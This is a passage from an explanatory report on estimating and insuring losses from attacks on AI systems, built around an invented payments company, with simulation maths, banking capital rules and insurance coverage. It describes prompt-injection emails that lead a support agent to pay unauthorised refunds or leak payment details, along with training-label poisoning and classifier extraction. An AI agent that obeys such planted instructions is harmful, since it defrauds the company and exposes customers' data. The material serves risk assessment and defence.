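The mean is well above $20,000 because costs can exceed the most likely value by much more than they can fall below it. With 2.4 loss events a year, the expected annual loss is about $74,000.

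Under this curve, only one event in 20 costs more than about $61,000, and none can cost more than the $100,000 maximum. But an expert who gives a "highest plausible" cost may only mean that higher costs are unlikely. Murray and colleagues warn that their three-point ranges probably understate the risk when rare losses are extremely large, and they recommend modelling those losses separately.

The company therefore tries two distributions with heavier tails. The first is a lognormal distribution, which has no maximum. Its most likely cost is still $20,000, but one event in 20 costs more than $100,000. The second uses the PERT curve for 98% of events and a cost of $1 million for each of the other 2%. In those events, the planted email might, for instance, also make the agent reveal customers' payment details.

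| Assumption | Average cost per event | Cost that 1 event in 100 exceeds or reaches | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PERT | $30,800 | $73,600 | $74,000 |
| Lognormal | $40,800 | $160,000 | $98,000 |
| PERT, with 2% of events at $1 million | $50,200 | $1,000,000 | $121,000 |

In the last row, a $1 million event expected about once in 21 years adds $47,000 to the expected annual loss. That amount is a reasonable guess for a leak of customer data, because IBM puts the average breach in financial services at $6.3 million, though many of the surveyed organisations may be larger than the payments company. The company uses the PERT range for ordinary refund fraud and keeps the $1 million event as a separate stress case, because its experts have no record to help them judge whether 2% is too high or too low.

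## Combining the scenarios into a distribution of yearly losses

The payments company now has an invented frequency and cost for each of its three scenarios:

| Scenario | Loss events a year | Cost per event | Expected annual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refund fraud | 2.37 | $5,000 to $100,000, average $30,800 | $73,000 |
| B: label poisoning | 0.2 | $300,000 | $60,000 |
| C: classifier extraction | 0.18 | $500,000 | $90,000 |
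| Total | 2.75 | | $223,000 |

Scenario A comes to $73,000 instead of the earlier $74,000 because the table uses 2.37 events a year without rounding it to 2.4. The total of $223,000 does not show how much a bad year could cost.

### Simulating a year

To find out, an analyst has a computer generate a large number of imaginary years:

1. Draw the number of events in each scenario from a Poisson distribution. If the average is λ, the probability of n events is e^(−λ) × λⁿ / n!.
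2. Draw a cost for each event. Refund frauds follow the PERT curve between $5,000 and $100,000, while every poisoning costs $300,000 and every extraction $500,000.
3. Add up the costs to get the year's loss.
4. Repeat this for 100,000 years.
5. Sort the yearly losses from smallest to largest. Their average is the expected annual loss, the 95,000th is the 95% value at risk, and the average of the last 5,000 is the expected shortfall.

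One simulated year might have three refund frauds costing $18,000, $26,000 and $41,000, no poisoning, and one extraction costing $500,000, for a total of $585,000. The next might have only one refund fraud, costing $12,000.

Scenarios B and C have fixed costs, so the analyst can check that part of the simulation by hand. The chance of a year without a poisoning is e^(−0.2), or 81.9%, and the chance of a year without an extraction is e^(−0.18), or 83.5%. If the two are independent, 68.4% of years have neither. The same formula gives the other rows (rounded):

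| Events in the year | Loss | Share of years | Share with this loss or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 68.4% | 68.4% |
| One poisoning | $300,000 | 13.7% | 82.1% |
| One extraction | $500,000 | 12.3% | 94.4% |
| Two poisonings | $600,000 | 1.4% | 95.7% |
| One of each | $800,000 | 2.5% | 98.2% |
| Anything worse | $900,000 or more | 1.8% | 100% |

The expected annual loss from B and C is $150,000. The 95% value at risk is $600,000 and the expected shortfall is about $870,000.

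The company loses nothing in about two years out of three, and at least $300,000, twice the average, in each of the others. If it set aside the average of $150,000 for the year, it would either have all of it left over or be at least $150,000 short.

Adding scenario A gives the full result:

| | Expected annual loss | 95% value at risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | $73,000 | $170,000 | $210,000 |
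| B and C | $150,000 | $600,000 | $870,000 |
| All three | $223,000 | $700,000 | $950,000 |

Half of all years cost less than about $100,000, so a typical year is much cheaper than the average.

Taken separately, A, B and C have values at risk of $170,000, $300,000 and $500,000. These add up to $970,000, more than the combined $700,000, because bad years for the three scenarios rarely coincide. Adding values at risk usually overstates the combined risk, but it can also understate it. More than 80% of years have no poisoning and more than 80% have no extraction, so both have a value at risk of zero at the 80% level. But only 68% of years have neither, so the combined value at risk at that level is $300,000.

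The estimate also depends on the number of simulated years. With only 1,000, about one run in five would give a 95% value at risk for B and C of $500,000, and about one in ten would give $800,000. With 100,000, practically every run gives $600,000.

Simulating more years does not correct wrong inputs, however. The simulation above treats the frequencies as known. To include uncertainty about them, the analyst can draw each frequency from a range at the start of every simulated year. If the experts' estimate for poisoning carries as much information as five years of data with one event, the chance of two or more poisonings in a year rises from 1.8% to 2.8%, although the expected number stays at 0.2.

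The assumed costs can make a much larger difference. The table leaves out the stress case for scenario A, in which 2% of refund frauds cost $1 million. Including it would raise the expected total by about a fifth and the 95% value at risk by about half, to just over $1 million. The company should therefore report the result both with and without the stress case.

### The loss distribution approach in banking

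Banks call this method the loss distribution approach. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2016), in *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach*, write a bank's annual loss as:

Z = Σ (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N), summed over the bank's risk cells

Here N is the number of losses in a risk cell during the year, and each X is the cost of one loss. A risk cell is one type of event in one line of business. The international rules had 56 cells, covering seven event types in each of eight business lines. The payments company has three scenarios instead.

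Banks could once use such models, with their supervisor's approval, to calculate the capital they had to hold against operational risk. The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* set the standard at the 99.9th percentile over one year, a loss that a bank should exceed only once in 1,000 years. Yet the rules required only five years of the bank's own loss data, which it had to combine with outside data, expert scenarios and information about its controls. Banks also had to add up the risk measures for different kinds of loss unless they convinced the supervisor that their correlation estimates were sound.

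The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (March 2016) proposed abolishing these models because they were complex and lacked comparability. Banks built them so differently that the results varied widely, and this had eroded confidence in reported capital ratios.

The replacement, adopted in December 2017, is a standard formula. According to the Bank for International Settlements' summary, *Operational risk standardised approach* (2019), the formula starts from a measure of the bank's income, then adjusts the result for the bank's loss record. The loss record is measured as 15 times the bank's average annual operational loss over the previous ten years. Countries have discretion over the use of loss data, according to ORX's *Basel III SMA implementation tracker*.

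Defenders of the models replied that the proposed formula would be less stable and less sensitive to risk. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 years of losses for banks whose true risk never changed, and found that the capital required by the formula could still more than double from one year to the next. They also objected that the formula treats earthquakes, cyberattacks and human errors as if they had the same causes, offers no reduction in capital for better risk management, and relies only on past data. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach* (2016), staff of Intesa Sanpaolo and Credit Suisse similarly objected that the formula does not link what managers do to how much capital the bank needs. *Standardized Measurement Approach (SMA) vs Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2025) makes much the same case.

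The figures on instability apply to the 2016 proposal, which multiplied small losses by 7 but losses above €100 million by 19. The final version multiplies all losses by 15, so its swings may be smaller. The objection that it looks only at the past still holds, and it matters for AI. If a bank lets a new AI agent pay refunds, for example, its loss record does not reflect the risk until attacks on that agent have succeeded.

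The simulations by Peters and colleagues also help to explain why regulators distrusted the models. They model a small bank with about 1,000 losses a year, ten of which come from a heavy-tailed lognormal distribution. Raising σ, which controls the spread of those ten, from 2.5 to 2.8 increases the average annual loss from €15 million to €21 million and the 99.9% value at risk from €260 million to €772 million. Ten years of records would contain only about 100 of these large losses, and an estimate of 2.5 based on them would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.2 to 2.9. Two banks with identical risks could therefore report capital needs that differ by a factor of three purely by chance.

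That is a strong reason not to base a legal minimum on such models, but a weaker reason not to use them internally. The payments company needs to know whether a control would reduce its own losses, which doesn't require its total to be comparable with another company's. It can also repeat the calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. It should be wary of the 99.9% level, though, because it has even less data than the banks had.

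Banks have kept some of their models for similar reasons. Risk.net's *Op risk modelling to survive move to SMA* reported that banks would reuse them for Pillar 2 capital, which covers risks specific to each bank. ORX's *Risk measurement modelling beyond AMA* (2024) found that many banks saw an opportunity to adapt them for day-to-day risk management.

### Enríquez's AI value at risk

Enríquez applies the same kind of simulation to a data poisoning attack. Criminals tamper with confidential data in a retrieval system so that a selection process favours men over women. The organisation loses productivity and may have to pay fines for breaking data protection law and the AI Act. The example has these inputs:

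| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events a year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Resistance strength | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Primary loss per event (productivity) | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of a secondary loss | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Secondary loss (fines and judgments) | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

Enríquez's 1,000 simulations give an expected annual loss of $55,884, with a 10th percentile of $30,743 and a 90th percentile of $87,879. The "AI value at risk" is $81,589.

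The average is easy to check. With PERT distributions, the inputs average 5.17 threat events a year, a primary loss of $4,167 and a secondary loss of $8,333. If every attack succeeded, the expected annual loss would be:

5.17 × ($4,167 + 80% × $8,333) = about $56,000

This is almost exactly the published figure, so nearly every simulated attack must succeed. In the FAIR model, an attack succeeds when the attacker's capability exceeds the system's resistance. Here capability is at least 20% and resistance is at most 30%, so attacks fail in fewer than 0.2% of draws. Removing the resistance would raise the expected loss by less than $100 a year.

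Enríquez includes accuracy and robustness in resistance strength, so the AI system's robustness has practically no effect on the result in this example. If resistance ranged from 20% to 60%, with 40% most likely, susceptibility would fall to about 76% and the expected annual loss to about $42,400. The model can therefore reflect robustness if the two ranges overlap enough. But Enríquez gives no formula for converting a measured accuracy into a resistance of 20% or 40%, and choosing one over the other changes the expected annual loss by about $13,500.

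The published range also seems too narrow. It is about as wide as it would be if a year with an average of five events always had exactly five, but real counts vary around their average. If they followed a Poisson distribution, the standard deviation of the annual loss would be about $32,000, rather than the roughly $22,000 that the published percentiles imply.

The largest problem is the value at risk itself. Enríquez first discards all results below the 10th percentile and above the 90th, then takes the 95th percentile of the remainder. Only the middle 80% of years are left, so this corresponds to the following percentile of all years:

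10 + 0.95 × 80 = 86

About 14% of years therefore have losses above the one labelled "95%". This explains why the AI value at risk of $81,589 is below the 90th percentile of $87,879, which would be impossible for an ordinary 95% value at risk.

Enríquez discards the extremes because the distribution is unstable there. This is a problem with 1,000 simulations, which leave only 50 results above the 95th percentile, but the remedy is to run more simulations. Cutting off the top tenth removes the years that a value at risk should describe. For scenarios B and C, it would delete every year that costs more than $500,000 and reduce the "95%" value at risk from $600,000 to $500,000.

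### Losses that occur together

The payments company's results assume that the scenarios are independent, which is probably too optimistic. Scenarios B and C can both begin with control of a shop's account. A ring that has copied the classifier can also use the copy to work out which false labels would do the most damage.

Suppose the company expects 0.8 poisonings in a year with an extraction and 0.08 in any other year. The overall average is still 0.2 poisonings a year, so the expected annual loss from B and C remains $150,000. The bad years become worse:

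| | B and C independent | Poisoning more likely after extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Years without a loss | 68% | 77% |
| Expected annual loss | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| 95% value at risk | $600,000 | $800,000 |
| Expected shortfall | $870,000 | $1,160,000 |

Under the root-cause rule, the company would record a poisoning planned with a stolen copy under scenario C. This changes the labels on the losses but not their total, and both losses still fall in the same year. The $500,000 for an extraction already includes $240,000 of extra card fraud prepared with the stolen copy, so the company must not count the copy's contribution a second time.

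Events within one scenario can also share a cause. The support agent uses a supplier's model, so a new prompt injection technique that works on that model could make many campaigns succeed at about the same time. A thief who stole the model's weights could develop such a technique in private and use it against all of the supplier's customers.

Suppose this happens in one year out of ten. In that year, fraudsters mount 24 campaigns against the company and all of them succeed, but staff stop half, leaving an average of 12 loss events. If the company averages 1.3 loss events in the other nine years, the overall average is still 2.37, but the 95% value at risk for scenario A alone roughly doubles, from $170,000 to about $360,000.

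In both examples, the simulation first draws whether the common cause is present, then uses the frequencies for that case. This method is easier to explain and challenge than a correlation coefficient, which the company has no data to estimate. Under the Basel Committee's former rules, banks similarly had to use expert scenarios to examine several losses happening at once, in case their assumed correlations were wrong.

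### Why adding more firms does not remove the risk

A shared supplier is a bigger problem for anyone who pools the losses of many firms, such as an insurer. If firms' losses are independent, some firms' good years largely offset others' bad years, so the average loss per firm becomes more predictable as the pool grows. Xu and colleagues prove that this no longer holds when all the firms can suffer a common failure, such as a faulty update to a model they all use.

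Let q be the probability of a common failure in a given year. The average loss per firm is μ₀ in a year without one and μ₁ in a year with one. Once it is known which kind of year it is, the firms' losses are independent, and for simplicity each has the same variance s² in both kinds of year. For N firms:

Variance of the average loss = s²/N + q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²

The first term comes from each firm's own luck and shrinks as N grows. The second comes from not knowing which kind of year it will be. If D stands for μ₁ − μ₀, the long-run average is μ₀ + qD. An ordinary year is qD below that average and a year of common failure is (1 − q)D above it. Weighting the squared distances by their probabilities gives:

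(1 − q) × (qD)² + q × ((1 − q)D)² = q(1 − q)D²

N does not appear in this expression, so adding firms cannot reduce it.

Suppose the firms in a pool lose an average of $70,000 each in an ordinary year and $1,070,000 each in a year of common failure. The chance of a common failure is 2% each year. Each firm's own losses have a standard deviation of $50,000 in either kind of year. These figures are also invented.

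| Firms in the pool | Standard deviation of the average loss, no common failure possible | With a 2% chance of common failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $149,000 |
| 100 | $5,000 | $140,000 |
| 10,000 | $500 | $140,000 |

The possibility of a common failure adds only $20,000 to the expected loss per firm, but in a pool of 10,000 firms it makes the standard deviation of the pool's yearly loss 280 times as large. An analyst with data only from years without a common failure would see very predictable losses and no sign of this risk.

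Xu and colleagues also show that a larger pool does not protect an insurer from ruin if it holds too little money per firm. With $500,000 for each firm, the insurer could easily pay for an ordinary year's losses, but a failure shared across firms would almost certainly bankrupt it. The chance of ruin therefore stays at about 2% a year however many firms join.

Spreading the firms across suppliers helps. If half used one supplier's model and half another's, and the two failed independently with the same 2% probability, the standard deviation for a large pool would fall from $140,000 to about $99,000. That is the best case, because a technique that works on one model may also work on another.

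## Choosing controls and insurance with the numbers

To judge a control, the payments company works out which number in its model the control changes, repeats the calculation and compares the saving with the control's cost. A control can change any of four numbers:

- Number of attempts: if the support agent answered only registered customers, fewer fraudsters would write to it.
- Susceptibility: a filter for planted instructions makes each attempt less likely to succeed.
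- Time to detection: better monitoring ends a loss sooner.
- Size of the loss: if the agent could refund only $250 instead of $500, the most likely cost of a refund fraud would fall from $20,000 to $15,000, because refunds make up half of it.

### Three controls compared

The company considers one control for each scenario. For refund fraud, it could stop answering a sender after 10 emails, which would cut the expected number of loss events from 2.37 to 0.57 a year.

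For label poisoning, the organization could test the classifier more often and detect the problem in 7 days instead of 30. Each poisoning would then cost $8,000 a day for 7 days plus $60,000, or $116,000, instead of $300,000.

For extraction, it could cut each shop's query limit from 10,000 a day to 5,000. A thief would need 40 days instead of 20, and the chance of finishing undetected would fall from 36% to 0.95^40, or 13%.

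| Control | Expected annual loss before | After | Saving | Yearly cost of the control | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 10-email limit | $73,000 | $18,000 | $55,000 | $15,000 | $40,000 |
| B: detection in 7 days | $60,000 | $23,000 | $37,000 | $15,000 | $22,000 |
| C: half the query limit | $90,000 | $32,000 | $58,000 | $40,000 | $18,000 |

The costs are invented, and much of each comes from inconvenience to legitimate users. The email limit costs $3,000 to run, plus $12,000 for staff to answer 2,000 genuine emails that exceed it. Faster detection costs $9,000 in analysts' time and $6,000 in false alarms, during which staff hold up genuine payments. The query limit costs $10,000 in exemptions for large shops and $30,000 in lost profit from shops that leave. These figures leave out customers who wait an extra day for an answer but stay with the shop.

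The email limit has the largest net saving, but it does the least for bad years:

| Control | Expected shortfall | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | $950,000 | |
| A: 10-email limit | $890,000 | $60,000 |
| B: detection in 7 days | $820,000 | $130,000 |
| C: half the query limit | $730,000 | $220,000 |

The order is now exactly reversed, because most of the worst years include an extraction and refund fraud adds comparatively little to them. To weigh the two tables against each other, the company can count the yearly cost of holding a reserve for bad years. Suppose the reserve equals the expected shortfall and each dollar in it costs 10 cents a year. The email limit is then worth $46,000 a year and the query limit $40,000. If each dollar in reserve costs more than about 14 cents a year, the query limit ranks first.

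With all three controls, the expected annual loss falls from $223,000 to $73,000. This reduction is the sum of the three separate reductions because each control acts on a different scenario. The expected shortfall falls by $380,000 to about $570,000. That is a smaller reduction than the $410,000 obtained by adding the separate reductions.

These results depend on how attackers respond. A fraudster who opens five email accounts can still send 50 emails. The email limit covers its cost as long as fewer than about 73% of fraudsters do this. The query limit stops covering its cost sooner, once about 30% of thieves use a second shop account.

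The case for the query limit also assumes that a slower extraction is just as noticeable each day, which is doubtful. If halving the daily queries also halves the daily chance of detection to 2.5%, the thief still has a 36% chance (0.975^40) of finishing undetected, and the limit saves nothing. The company should test this assumption before spending $40,000 a year on the limit.

### Guarantees and filters

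Some controls make an action impossible whatever the attacker writes. If the payment system refuses more than two unapproved refunds a month to any one card, an attacker can't get a third by planting instructions, because the language model can't override the rule. A fraudster with one card can get at most $1,000 a month, but ten cards would still allow $10,000 because the limit applies to each card rather than each person.

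*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026), a blueprint for insuring AI agents, contrasts such guarantees with filters that a creative attacker can bypass. Its example of a guaranteed defence is CaMeL, which separates an agent's instructions from the data it handles. With such a design, an email can supply an order number but cannot change which actions the agent takes. A customer who falsely claims that a parcel never arrived may still get a refund, but that is ordinary fraud, which human staff face too.

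An AI agent is vulnerable to data theft when it can access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, a combination called the "lethal trifecta". In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that filters reach about 95% accuracy on known attack patterns, and that the only certain defence is to remove one of the three abilities. If each planted instruction has a 5% chance of passing a filter, independently of the others, the chance that at least one in 50 passes is 92%.

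The support agent has all three abilities. Taking away its power to pay refunds would prevent false refunds but not leaks, since it could still send somebody's payment details in a reply. Showing it only the sender's own payments would limit what it could leak.

A filter can still be good value. One that cut the success rate per email from 1% to 0.2% would save about $55,000 a year, as much as the email limit. But the 0.2% comes from a test, and attackers who adapt can raise it. If fraudsters found a way around the filter after six months and the supplier took the rest of the year to repair it, the saving would be about $28,000. The company should therefore enter the filter's saving as a range that starts near zero.

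Two controls on the same scenario also overlap. If the email limit is already in place, adding the filter would reduce the expected annual loss from $18,000 to $4,000, so the filter would be worth only $14,000 a year.

### What insurance covers in 2026

Insurance can pay for losses that remain after the company has chosen its controls. Until recently, most policies neither mentioned AI nor excluded it, a situation that insurers call "silent AI". Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?*, a law firm's guide to 2026 renewals, describes how insurers are replacing this silence with explicit cover or, more often, exclusions. They are doing so separately for each type of policy:

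| Policy | Position on AI losses in 2026 | Possible claim at the payments company |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Usually still covers break-ins, data breaches and fraud that involve AI | The support agent reveals customers' payment details |
| Technology errors and omissions | Some insurers exclude AI outputs, others add narrow AI cover | A shop sues because the classifier blocked its customers |
| General liability | Insurers can add a standard exclusion for generative AI | Few, as neither system is likely to injure anyone |
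| Directors and officers | Some policies exclude any use of AI | Shareholders sue over a poisoning that managers hid |
| AI liability | Covers defined AI failures | The support agent pays refunds without authority |

Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusions that insurers had filed for general liability policies in 49 US states by mid-2026. Exclusions in cyber policies are less common. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) reports that cyber policies typically cover unauthorised access whether a person or an AI gains it, and that insurers have not yet widely adopted exclusions that would deny cover to a victim such as Hugging Face. The operator of the attacking agent is less protected, because its own cyber policy does not automatically cover harm to others. The policy would need to cover "system failure",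 and the facts would need to fit that definition.

In Scenario A, the difficulty is whether prompt injection counts as unauthorised access to a computer system, which Leung and colleagues note is still unsettled. The fraudster only sent an email to a public inbox, so an insurer could argue that there was no break-in. The company could reply that nobody authorised the refund.

Insurers are cautious about saying which policy pays for an AI loss. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a September report by the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM that sets out four AI loss scenarios: deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a defective output that harms a third party, and an outage at an AI provider. The report states that each scenario triggers different policies but does not specify which.

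Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Insurers had taken a visible position on 461 of the 1,430 combinations. Of those, 52.7% were explicitly covered, 27.5% were unclear and 19.7% were excluded. Eight products explicitly covered data poisoning. These figures come mainly from public descriptions rather than signed contracts, so Leung and colleagues treat the share with explicit cover as an upper limit.

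A policy can pay out much less than it appears to. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, a $5 million policy might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Bloomberg Law found that some AI policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. The payments company retrains its classifier every week, so it should ask whether each new version would still count as the declared model.

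The insurer Cowbell plans to sell AI liability cover to small and medium-sized American businesses from January 2027, National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports. It may cover misdirected transactions and agents that exceed their authority, which sounds close to scenario A. Available limits are far too low for the largest developers. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re's policy covers up to $50 million, while potential liabilities are tens of billions of dollars or more.

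### Pricing without claims history

Since insurers have few past claims on AI policies, Trout and colleagues, whose lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, propose building up the expected loss from other evidence:

Expected loss = severity × probability × usage

The insurer can estimate severity from the cost of similar incidents that did not involve AI. It can also find an upper bound through red teaming, for example by checking how much customer data testers can extract or how large a payment they can trigger. It can estimate probability by running the system on realistic tasks and counting failures. For usage, it can measure how much work the system does instead of relying on the company's revenue. The insurer then adjusts the result for the system's design, its sector and the chance that many customers suffer losses together, and divides by 1 minus its profit margin.

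Red teaming tests the customer's present system, whereas claims tables describe older systems at other companies. But it gives only a provisional upper bound on losses, since a better attacker may do more damage than the testers did. A spending limit in the payment system is stronger evidence of an upper bound.

Usage is also a better guide to accidents than to attacks. The support agent handles 300,000 emails a year and has 2.37 expected loss events, or 7.9 per million emails. At $30,800 per event, the formula gives the same $73,000 as before. If the company gained enough genuine customers to double its email, the formula would give $146,000, even if the number of fraudsters stayed the same.

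Failures that affect many customers at once are harder still to insure, because adding more firms to a pool does not remove that risk. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model for now. They admit that without detailed logs, an insurer often cannot tell such a failure from a customer's configuration mistake. The payments company could face a dispute over which of the two caused its loss if a new prompt injection technique worked on every agent built on its supplier's model.

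### Trace-economic underwriting

Xu and colleagues developed a more detailed method, trace-economic underwriting. They object to charging one price per AI product, because the same model can be harmless in a test environment and ruinous in a financial one. They instead estimate the loss for each episode, which consists of a customer, a task and a trace (the record of the agent's actions). Fixed rules convert the trace into dollars:

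1. Sort each action into a class, such as reading, writing, deleting or paying.
2. Score it on how far the damage could spread, how uncertain the action is, when it occurs and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. Multiply the result by a rating for irreversibility, so that reading a file scores zero.
3. Combine the scores into one risk score, R, giving extra weight to the most dangerous actions.
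4. Convert R into a probability of loss, then multiply by the amount the customer could claim after the deductible and up to the policy limit.

In one example, an agent takes ten actions to repair a program and update a live database. The average score is 0.070, but the database update alone scores 0.621:

R = 0.6 × 0.070 + 0.4 × 0.621 = 0.290

Probability of loss = 1 / (1 + e^(3 − 6R)) = 22.1%

With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453, and charges for bad outcomes and administration bring the premium to $12,324. The probability is sensitive to how the rules treat dangerous actions. Elsewhere, the paper defines the 40% part as the average of the worst fifth of actions. Using that definition here would mean averaging two actions and would lower the probability to about 13%.

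Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a synthetic portfolio with four types of customer, in five runs of 5,000 episodes. A single price for the whole product differed from the expected loss by $17,700 per episode on average, while a price based on the trace differed by $569. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per episode, and some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000.

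That large improvement comes partly from how the data were simulated. The simulation gives each episode a true probability of failure and generates the trace from it with some random noise, so a method that reads the trace can largely recover that probability. The experiment shows that a single price is very inaccurate if customers differ this much and traces are this informative, but it cannot show that real traces are this informative. On 5,000 real coding traces, the risk score ranked a failed run above a successful one only about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

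In the second experiment, Xu and colleagues took 1,000 real traces from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work, and assigned customers and dollar losses to them. They then compared ways of deciding when to stop or review an agent. Their rule is to intervene when the expected loss avoided exceeds the cost of intervening. In the database example, an $80 review would be worthwhile if it prevented just over 1% of the expected loss.

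| Policy | Episodes with an intervention | Expected shortfall, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing only | 0% | About $11,000 |
| Intervene whenever the agent uses a dangerous tool | 25.7% | $5,018 |
| Intervene when the trace justifies the cost | 18.8% | $3,069 |

The last policy cut the tail loss by 72%. A panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction but intervened in 51.3% of episodes. The agents' actions were real, but the method's rules set the losses and the effectiveness of each intervention. Nobody reran the agents with a reviewer present to measure how much damage the reviewer prevented. The 72% is therefore good evidence that the method selects episodes that are dangerous under its own rules, but weaker evidence that it would reduce actual financial losses.

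In an audit, an expert reviewer left 295 of 300 labels unchanged. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewer started from suggested answers, which makes agreement more likely. Xu and colleagues accept that the audit does not confirm the size of the losses, and they present their results as a comparison of policies rather than final insurance rates.

### Why a premium does not prevent a loss

Accurate prices did not reduce the tail loss in either experiment. Insurance changes who pays for a deleted database but does not restore it. Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated a market of 300 firms in which insurance similarly absorbed losses without making any system safer. With the same underlying AI risks, access to insurance reduced the average number of bankruptcies from 4.33 to 1.33 and raised AI adoption from 75% to 84%. The simulation held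 moral hazard constant, so it cannot show whether insured firms become careless.

Suppose an insurer agrees to cover everything above the first $100,000 of each loss event at the payments company. Refund fraud losses never exceed that amount, so the insurer expects to pay only for poisoning ($40,000 a year) and extraction ($72,000 a year). If the insurer's margin is 30% of the premium, the premium is $112,000 / 0.7, or $160,000 a year. The company's average yearly cost rises by $48,000, but its expected shortfall falls from $950,000 to about $320,000 before the premium, or about $480,000 including it.

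If the premium stays at $160,000 whatever the company does, the three controls save it only $67,000 a year, because the insurer receives the rest of the benefit. The controls cost $70,000, so the insured company would be better off without them.

An insurer that takes the controls into account would expect to pay only $29,000 in claims and could charge $41,000. The company would then save $186,000 a year in premium and uninsured losses by spending $70,000 on the controls. Even a partial adjustment to the premium could be enough. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and a 25% discount here would save another $40,000 a year.

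## Keeping the assessment current and judging whether it is sound

The payments company's choice of controls depends on inputs that can go out of date. Fraudsters find new techniques, the supplier updates the model behind the support agent, and managers give the agent new powers. The company therefore has to notice when an input changes. It also needs someone outside the team to check that the calculation was sound. The figures below describe the company before it buys any controls.

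### Key risk indicators

A key risk indicator is a measurement that an organisation tracks because a change in it signals a change in risk. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in a passage reproduced on myctrl.tools, suggests several for the security of AI systems, including red-teaming results, the rate of anomalous events, incident response times and "time-to-bypass", which is presumably how long a tester needs to get past a defence.

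For a loss estimate, each indicator should update a particular input of the model. The company should also agree on a threshold and an action before it sees the readings, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why a bad reading does not count. These are invented indicators for manipulation (A), poisoning (B) and theft (C):

| Indicator | Unit | Source | Model input | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
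| A: attack success rate | Successes in 400 test emails | Monthly test on a copy of the agent | Chance of success per email | 9 or more | Recalculate A and find the technique that worked |
| A: attack campaigns | Campaigns a month | Support inbox logs | Threat event frequency | 4 or more | Update the frequency and look for a newly published attack |
| A: false refunds that staff stop | Number out of 20 | Quarterly exercise | Chance that staff stop the loss | 5 or fewer | Give staff more time for each refund |
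| B: fraud reports with verified origin | % of the week's reports | Cardholders' banks | Chance that false labels reach the training set | Below 80% | Leave unconfirmed reports out of the next retraining |
| B: time to detection | Days | Exercise with marked false labels | Days of extra fraud | More than 30 | Recalculate B and test the classifier more often |
| C: queries from linked shop accounts | Queries a day | Scoring interface logs | Number of extraction attempts | More than 10,000 from one group | Hide exact scores from the group and investigate |
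| C: agreement between the 90-day-old classifier and the current one | % of blocked payments | Monthly comparison | Days that a copy stays useful | Above 80% | Raise the 60 days assumed in C |

The company set the three thresholds for A by working out how often results would cross them by luck alone. If the true success rate is still 1%, a test of 400 emails has about a 2% chance of producing nine or more successes. Over 12 monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22%.

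Keeping false alarms this rare makes detection slow. If the success rate doubles to 2%, a single test has only a 41% chance of reaching nine successes, and the chance that at least one of three tests does so is 79%. Lowering the threshold to seven would raise the chance per test to 69%, but the company would then get more than one false alarm a year.

A reading can also update an input gradually. Suppose the company treats its estimate of 12 campaigns a year as one year of data, then detects 12 campaigns in six months. The updated frequency is (12 + 12) / (1 + 0.5), or 16 a year, and the expected annual loss from refund fraud rises from $73,000 to about $97,000.

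Some popular security counts cannot be used to update any input to the assessment. For example, the number of attack emails a filter blocks can rise because there are more attacks or because the filter has improved.

### Events that require a new estimate

Some changes are too important to leave until the next monthly reading. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), a law firm's summary of new guidance for American bank examiners, reports that checking a system at one point in time may not be enough if model updates, prompts or a supplier's changes can alter its behaviour. The payments company makes a new estimate at once after any of these events:

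- A new model version: an update can change the chance of success per email, so the company repeats the 400-email test before the support agent uses the new version.
- A new tool or permission: suppose the agent's refund limit rises from $500 to $2,000 and fraudsters get the same number of refunds. The most likely cost of a refund fraud then rises from $20,000 to $50,000. The attack success rate is still 1%, so a test that measures only that rate would miss the change.
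- A new data source: if the company buys fraud labels from another payments firm, a fraud ring can get false labels in through that firm. Scenario B then needs a separate estimate for the new route.
- A published attack: suppose a new technique works on 10% of emails. Almost every campaign would succeed, and the expected loss from refund fraud over the next month would rise from $6,000 to $15,000, or to $46,000 if three times as many fraudsters tried. If it costs $20,000 to have staff approve every refund for that month, doing so is worthwhile only in the second case.
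- A near miss: this is an attack that got past at least one defence but caused no loss. If a clerk stops a false refund because she happens to know the customer, the company has learned that its agent is vulnerable, not that its checks are reliable.

The supplier may change its model without telling anyone. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to review whether their contracts require notice of changes. The company can also send the same 50 test emails to a copy of the agent every night and check whether its answers suddenly change.

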